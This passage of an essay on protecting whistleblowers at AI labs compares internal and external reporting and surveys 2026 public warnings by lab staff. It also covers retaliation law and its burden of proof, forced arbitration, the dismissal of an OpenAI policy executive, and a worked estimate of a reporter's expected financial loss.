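Employers generally want staff to raise a concern inside the company first, and they have good reasons. If a software fault spoiled the 40 runs, a colleague could find that out in an hour, while an official would first have to learn how the test works. The company can also stop a launch that same day. Wilson and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that fixing a problem internally avoids the damage of a public scandal and makes an early correction more likely.

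Those who think employees should be free to choose where they report reply that an internal report can warn the wrong person. In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior banker whom its chief executive, Jes Staley, had helped to recruit. Staley had the bank's security staff try to find out who wrote the letters, but they failed. British regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 over the attempt. Security staff at an AI lab with detailed access logs might have succeeded.

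Internal reports can also cause delay. In April 2014 Tyler Shultz emailed the chief executive of Theranos, a blood-testing company, to say that the company was discarding inconvenient results. Her deputy sent him an insulting reply, and he resigned. His colleague Erika Cheung had raised similar problems inside the company and also left. In September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived that month, and by January they had found failings that put patients in immediate jeopardy. Patients had kept receiving unreliable results during the 17 months between Shultz's email and Cheung's letter. Fear of the company's lawyers probably explains part of that delay. No rule made Cheung wait, but a duty to exhaust internal channels would only have made the delay longer.

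Problems that companies fix quietly rarely become famous, so neither case shows that internal reporting usually fails. Most recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first reported internally, so employees rarely seem to need a law to make them do so. Such a law mainly affects the minority who have a reason to avoid their managers, and they can lose protection if they misjudge whether an exception applies.

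In 2011, companies wanted the SEC to require employees to report internally first. The SEC refused, but it gave employees incentives to do so. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the day she reported internally, so someone who reports in the meantime doesn't get priority over her for an award. Using the company's channel can also increase the award. Under a similar rule, the evaluator could wait a week for her lab's answer without weakening her claim to an award.

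Letting employees choose whether to report internally first seems the better rule for confidential reports to an official. It also gives a lab a reason to improve its own channel, since staff who distrust it can go straight to the official. Employers have a much stronger case for requiring internal reporting first when an employee wants to go to the press, because nobody can take back what the press has been told.

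### Warning the public without revealing secrets

In 2026 several lab employees went public, and none has been shown to have disclosed confidential information. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted the most attention. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he first took his concerns to Anthropic's bosses and considered moving to a safety role. He decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race".

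Politicians responded within days. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible for the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House on AI. Other events that week are harder to credit to Coxon. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI the day after the resignation, but he asked about the July attack on Hugging Face. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the same day, but the legislature must already have passed it.

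The clearest result was Coxon's testimony before the New York City Council on 5 October, at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit, which develops Grok, didn't comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. Coxon told the council that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that frontier development had to slow down.

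The New York City Council was considering a bill to protect employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific threat from AI to public health or safety. Another bill would give people who report violations a quarter of whatever the city recovers, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. One of the proposed AI rules has a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, a quarter of which is $6,250. That would do little to persuade someone with millions in shares to report, unless there were hundreds of violations. None of these bills had become law by the time of the hearing.

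Coxon has not slowed the labs, and he doesn't claim to have. On 19 November he stood with protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters as the company ended its first day on the stock market worth $1.3 trillion. He told AFP, in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), that only political action would slow the labs. Ten days earlier he had called his OpenAI shares "blood money" but said he would keep them. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations. His finances became news because his warning rested on his own judgement, so its persuasiveness depended on how much people trusted him, whereas a genuine test report would be equally informative whoever leaked it.

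David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, left in late September and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. Geo News (2026) reports his view that OpenAI's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous. His article offered an insider's opinion of how the company makes decisions, but no public report links it to a specific change there or an official investigation. News of the three dismissals at OpenAI soon drew attention away from it.

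In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The 2024 letter on a right to warn had only thirteen signatories. A lab can't easily fire hundreds of its own staff, so signing together gives employees some protection that no statute provides. Large numbers also make it hard to dismiss the concern as the view of a few malcontents. In September an Anthropic spokesperson said the company wanted to work with the industry on the pace of new releases, though the timing may have had more to do with Coxon's resignation two days earlier than with the letter. CBS News reported that the White House was still pressing ahead with advanced AI.

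All of these people warned of a danger, which is different from disclosing evidence of one. A warning lets outsiders know what an informed person believes. It can put a subject on the political agenda and usually reveals nothing confidential, but an official can't fine a company on the basis of a researcher's fears. Evidence, such as a dated log or a set of missing results, gives the official something to check. People who provide it can face claims over trade secrets and breach of contract, and publishing it is riskier than giving it to an official.

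Some public statements fall in between. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger published no document, but he is one of the people who would know whether the company had a plan. A legislator could check his claim by asking Anthropic to produce one.

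The evaluator could combine the two by sending the full results to the attorney general in confidence and saying publicly only that she thinks the launch should wait. The public statement might get the attorney general to read her report sooner. It would also give her lab reason to suspect her if the attorney general's office then asked for the missing runs.

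## Retaliation: how it is proved and what it costs

If the evaluator's lab works out that she told the attorney general about the missing runs, it might dismiss her. That is retaliation only if the lab dismisses her because of the report. The lab can still dismiss her, as it could any other employee, for harassing a colleague or doing her job badly.

Suppose she reports the runs on Monday, and on Friday the lab dismisses her for copying 10,000 unrelated files to a private laptop. The timing suggests retaliation, but if the lab dismissed two other people that year for copying files, and neither had reported anything, her dismissal is probably ordinary discipline. If the lab only warned those two, her report may explain the harsher penalty. Milder penalties are harder to judge, because a manager who moves her to a dull project can nearly always give another reason.

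### The burden of proof

Courts applying Sarbanes-Oxley or California's whistleblower law look for the reason in two steps:

1. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision. It need not be the main one.
2. If she succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing had she never reported.

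The employer has the heavier burden of proof. AALRR's *California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* explains that the employer needs clear and convincing evidence, which shows a high probability that something is true, while the employee only has to show that her claim is more likely true than not.

The leading federal case concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his research. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him despite a recent strong review. UBS fired him. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge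 hadn't required him to prove retaliatory intent.

In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not require a whistleblower to prove retaliatory intent. An employee can therefore win even if her manager bore her no ill will and, for instance, dismissed her only to placate another department. UBS, the employer in the case, had warned that innocent employers would be held liable. The court replied that an employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not reported. Records of how a company treated other staff are therefore some of the best evidence for either side.

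California has prescribed the two steps since 2003, but some courts kept using an older test. Under that test, an employer only had to offer evidence of a lawful reason, and the employee then had to prove that the reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, lost under the older test. He said the company had fired him for complaining about an order to alter the tint of certain paints. Epstein Becker Green's *Burden Shifting California Supreme Court Settles Confusion over Section 1102.5 Claims* explains that altering the tint would have saved PPG from buying back unpopular colours. In 2022 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* that courts must use the two-step test.

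The choice of test matters most when the employer may have had both legitimate and retaliatory reasons. Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer who missed two deadlines and also reported a danger. Under the older test, the lab could cite the deadlines, and she would have to show that they were an excuse. Proskauer's *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022) explains that under California's test, she can meet her burden even if the lab also had legitimate reasons. The lab must then prove that it would have dismissed her over the deadlines alone.

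SB 53 uses the same two steps. The EU directive helps employees more. Once an employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must justify its action. New York courts have generally applied the older test to section 740, so an engineer there has broader protection for warning about a danger but may find retaliation harder to prove.

### Remedies and delays

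An employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can get her job back, her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Dodd-Frank doubles the lost pay, and the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too. She may not want the job back if it means working for the manager she accused, so many people take money instead.

Murray's jury awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for other harm, and his legal fees and costs came to about $1.77 million, according to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One*. UBS had fired him in February 2012. In February 2025, the appeals court threw out the verdict again because it thought an instruction to the jury was too loose. The judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. Murray then faced another trial, 13 years after he was fired. Few cases last this long, and most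 settle, but a company can usually afford to wait longer than a person without a salary.

Interim relief can shorten the wait. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department can order a company to take an employee back while the case continues, but in 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce one such order. SB 53 also allows a judge to grant temporary relief. Britain has a faster procedure, in which a worker has seven days after her dismissal to ask an employment tribunal to keep her pay going until the full hearing. The tribunal can grant this if it finds she is likely to win, and she doesn't have to repay the money if she loses.

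### Forced arbitration

Some lab employees can't take a retaliation claim to court. By submitting a job application, applicants accept OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement*, which requires nearly all employment disputes, including those over whistleblowing and retaliation, to be decided by a single private arbitrator without a jury. The agreement exempts Sarbanes-Oxley claims, but this offers little protection to OpenAI's staff while the company remains private. Employees may still report to government agencies and talk openly about retaliation.

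OpenAI pays almost all the arbitrator's costs, which helps an employee with little money. Each side may question up to three fact witnesses under oath before the hearing, unless the arbitrator allows more. If a manager, a vice president, a lawyer and two human resources staff all took part in a dismissal, the employee has to guess which three know the real reason. She can't combine her case with a colleague's, and a ruling that OpenAI retaliated against her wouldn't bind the arbitrator in the next employee's case. An employee who suspects a pattern of retaliation may therefore have to prove it from the beginning.

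In a 2011 paper, the labour scholar Alexander Colvin studied employment cases that went to the American Arbitration Association under agreements written by employers. Employees won 21% of the cases an arbitrator decided, and those cases took about a year on average. Employees win more often in court, but those who get to court tend to be better paid and have stronger claims, so arbitration probably explains only part of the gap.

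### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote rules for how people may use its products. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT users have sexually explicit conversations. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beiermeister also thought the company's guardrails against child exploitation content were too weak and that it couldn't reliably keep adult material from teenagers.

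The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination* reports that OpenAI told her the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". The company said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Some coverage hinted that the accusation arose from a mentoring programme for women she had started there, but nobody has published what she allegedly did.

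To win under California's general whistleblower law, she would first have to show that her objections were protected. A warning that weak guardrails would let ChatGPT produce child sexual abuse material might be protected, because such material is illegal, but an opinion that explicit chat is a bad product would not be. She would also have to show that she gave the warning to someone with authority over her or the power to correct the problem, but the published accounts mention only "colleagues".

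She would then have to show that her objections contributed to her dismissal. Sam Altman announced the adult mode in October 2025, and OpenAI dismissed her within about three months, after a leave of absence whose reason is not public. The close timing might be enough to meet her burden, but only if the people who dismissed her knew about her objections.

OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. It would have a good case if the colleague complained before she objected, an outside investigator upheld the complaint, and the company had dismissed other executives for similar conduct. It would have a weak case if a manager had gone looking for complaints in December, or if executives who did worse had kept their jobs. None of these facts is public.

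OpenAI dropped the adult mode in March. According to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), investors and internal teams had raised safety concerns, and ChatGPT misjudged users' ages more than 10% of the time. Beiermeister's worries were evidently reasonable, but that doesn't show why she was dismissed. If other staff raised the same worries and kept their jobs, the reversal may even support the company's account.

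Outsiders can rarely settle a case like this. An employer may owe confidentiality to the person who complained, and the files needed to compare the employee's case with others stay in human resources. The employee doesn't know what the executives discussed. Both explanations can be true, since a company may act on a real complaint more eagerly because it dislikes the person accused. The same difficulty affects the three dismissals of October 2026. NPR reported that OpenAI attributes them to mishandled information, while the researchers attribute them to their outspokenness about safety.

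No lawsuit by Beiermeister is publicly known, but she may have settled or gone to arbitration. A court case would reveal more than either. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a suit in California state court by an engineer who says xAI fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. His claims are unproven, but xAI will have to answer them in public unless it settles or gets the case moved to arbitration.

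### What happens to people who report

The best-known figures on retaliation come from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds and stayed anonymous in 37% of those cases, which leaves about 17 named people. Of these, 82%, or about 14, reportedly were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

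Seventeen people is a very small sample, and they weren't typical. The study covers only frauds that became public and led to a substantial settlement or a bankruptcy, so it leaves out problems that a company fixed after someone raised them privately. Some of the evidence of harm comes from the employees' own allegations. Five of the 17 had also sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had lost their jobs for reporting or had reported in revenge for losing them.

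A broader survey found a much lower rate. For a 2008 report, A. J. Brown and colleagues questioned 7,663 Australian public servants, and 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said managers or colleagues had treated them badly. But the survey covered current employees, so it missed anyone an agency had already driven out. The risk to an AI researcher who raises an ordinary concern with her manager is probably closer to 22%, while the 82% figure is more relevant to someone who exposes a scandal under her own name.

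People who complain to the Labor Department about retaliation rarely get a ruling in their favour. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases that the department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to its judges. Many lost on technical grounds, such as filing late or working for a company the law didn't cover. These win rates leave out settlements. The Government Accountability Office later found that about a fifth of all whistleblower complaints the department closed in 2007 ended in the employee's favour, nearly always through a settlement.

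None of this shows how many complaints deserved to succeed. Some employees with strong cases settle before the department hears of them, and others never complain because they can't afford to. Both Labor Department studies are also old, and neither included anyone who had warned about AI. But the department is unlikely to restore an employee's job within a few months.

### Fairness, loyalty and hostile colleagues

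Colleagues can make a reporter's life miserable even if managers obey the law. Psychologists have mostly studied why people report, but their experiments also suggest why others resent it. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies, each with 83 to 157 people recruited online.

In one study, 142 people wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they would be to report each of seven offences, from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, the fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47. The essays made the biggest difference when the offender was a relative or close friend, and they had almost no effect when the offender was a stranger.

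Another study asked people to recall wrongdoing by someone they knew. Fairness featured in 44 of the 61 accounts by people who had reported the wrongdoing, but in 4 of the 74 by people who had kept quiet. Loyalty featured in about half of the accounts by people who had kept quiet.

Waytz and colleagues also tested behaviour, though with little at stake. Participants saw shoddy work, supposedly by the previous participant, and could recommend barring that person from future studies. Those who had just written about fairness among online workers were somewhat more willing to do so (4.36) than those who had written about loyalty (3.72).

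These effects are modest, the samples were small, and no participant risked a career. But if people keep quiet out of loyalty, they may well see a colleague who reports as a traitor, especially in a close-knit team. Guilt probably adds to the hostility. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) note that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who speak out against it. An evaluator who exposes 40 missing runs implies that everyone who signed off on the test was careless or dishonest.

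A lab can make reporting look less like betrayal. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that employees often have to choose between loyalties, and that reminding them of the larger groups they belong to may make reporting easier. A manager could tell a team that reporting a bad test protects the whole company and its users, but this won't persuade them if the last person to report one lost her job for it.

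### An illustrative calculation

The figures below are invented to show how legal rules change the financial risk of speaking. An employee has $2 million in vested equity. If she reports a danger, there is a 20% chance that her lab dismisses her and takes or permanently blocks her shares. If that happens, she also loses $500,000 in pay during a year out of work and spends $300,000 on a lawsuit, so the total at stake is $2.8 million. She has a 40% chance of winning everything back after four years, and a dollar received then is worth 80 cents to her today.

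Let *p* be the chance of retaliation, *w* the chance of winning, *v* the present value of a dollar recovered later, and *T* the total at stake. Her expected loss is

*p* × [(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *v*)] × *T* = 0.2 × [0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2] × $2.8 million = $380,800.

If the lab obeyed an express ban on taking or blocking equity, she would risk only her pay and legal costs. For interim reinstatement, suppose a judge releases her shares and restores her pay after three months in every case she would eventually win. For a reward, suppose her report has a 10% chance of earning her $3 million in four years, whether or not the lab retaliates.

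| Rule | Expected loss | Worst outcome | Chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $380,800 | Loses $2.8 million | 12% |
| Ban on taking or blocking equity | $108,800 | Loses $800,000 | 12% |
| Interim reinstatement | $342,800 | Loses $2.8 million | 12% |
| Interim reinstatement that raises her chance of winning to 60% | $234,200 | Loses $2.8 million | 8% |
| Reward | $140,800 | Loses $2.8 million | About 11% |

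The reward and the ban reduce her expected loss by similar amounts, but only the ban removes the risk of losing her shares. That matters greatly to someone like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose OpenAI equity made up most of his family's wealth. The ban would also have to cover exclusion from tender offers, or the lab could leave her with shares she can't sell.

Interim reinstatement by itself does little for an employee, because it mainly speeds up payments she would have received anyway. It is much more valuable if the salary lets her see the case through instead of accepting a poor settlement.

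The result depends on its assumptions. With no special rule, her expected loss falls to $95,200 if the chance of retaliation is 5%, and rises to about $581,000 if her legal costs are as high as Murray's, although some lawyers take such cases for a share of the winnings.

### Whether rewards attract bad reports

A federal law pays people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The law matters most in healthcare, where the government is a major customer. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and company hierarchy. A smaller share of investors' lawsuits was frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere, which is some evidence against critics' fear that rewards encourage people to exaggerate.

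That is encouraging, but the measure is indirect. It counts weak lawsuits by shareholders, so it leaves out bad reports from employees that could waste an official's time without leading to a lawsuit. In a 2021 study, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos examined more than 5,000 lawsuits filed by whistleblowers themselves. Where courts made rewards easier to win, people filed more suits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them. If rewards had mostly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

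Rewards attract some worthless tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. But it pays only for information that leads to a successful case, and it made awards to 47 people that year. It can also bar people who repeatedly file frivolous claims for awards. An agency with a handful of AI specialists would need similar rules and enough staff to spot urgent warnings.

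Rewarding whistleblowers with a percentage of the penalty works better for reports of fraud than for reports of danger. An employee who expects a share may gain by waiting until the harm grows, and if a lab creates a danger without breaking the law, there is no penalty to share. Even when a lab does break the law, the reward may be small. SB 53 offers no reward, and its largest fine for one violation is $1 million. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of that, the SEC's highest rate, an employee would receive $300,000, which is less than the $380,800 she stands to lose in the example. A fixed payment for a warning that officials confirm would make more sense, provided they could pay it before anyone was hurt.
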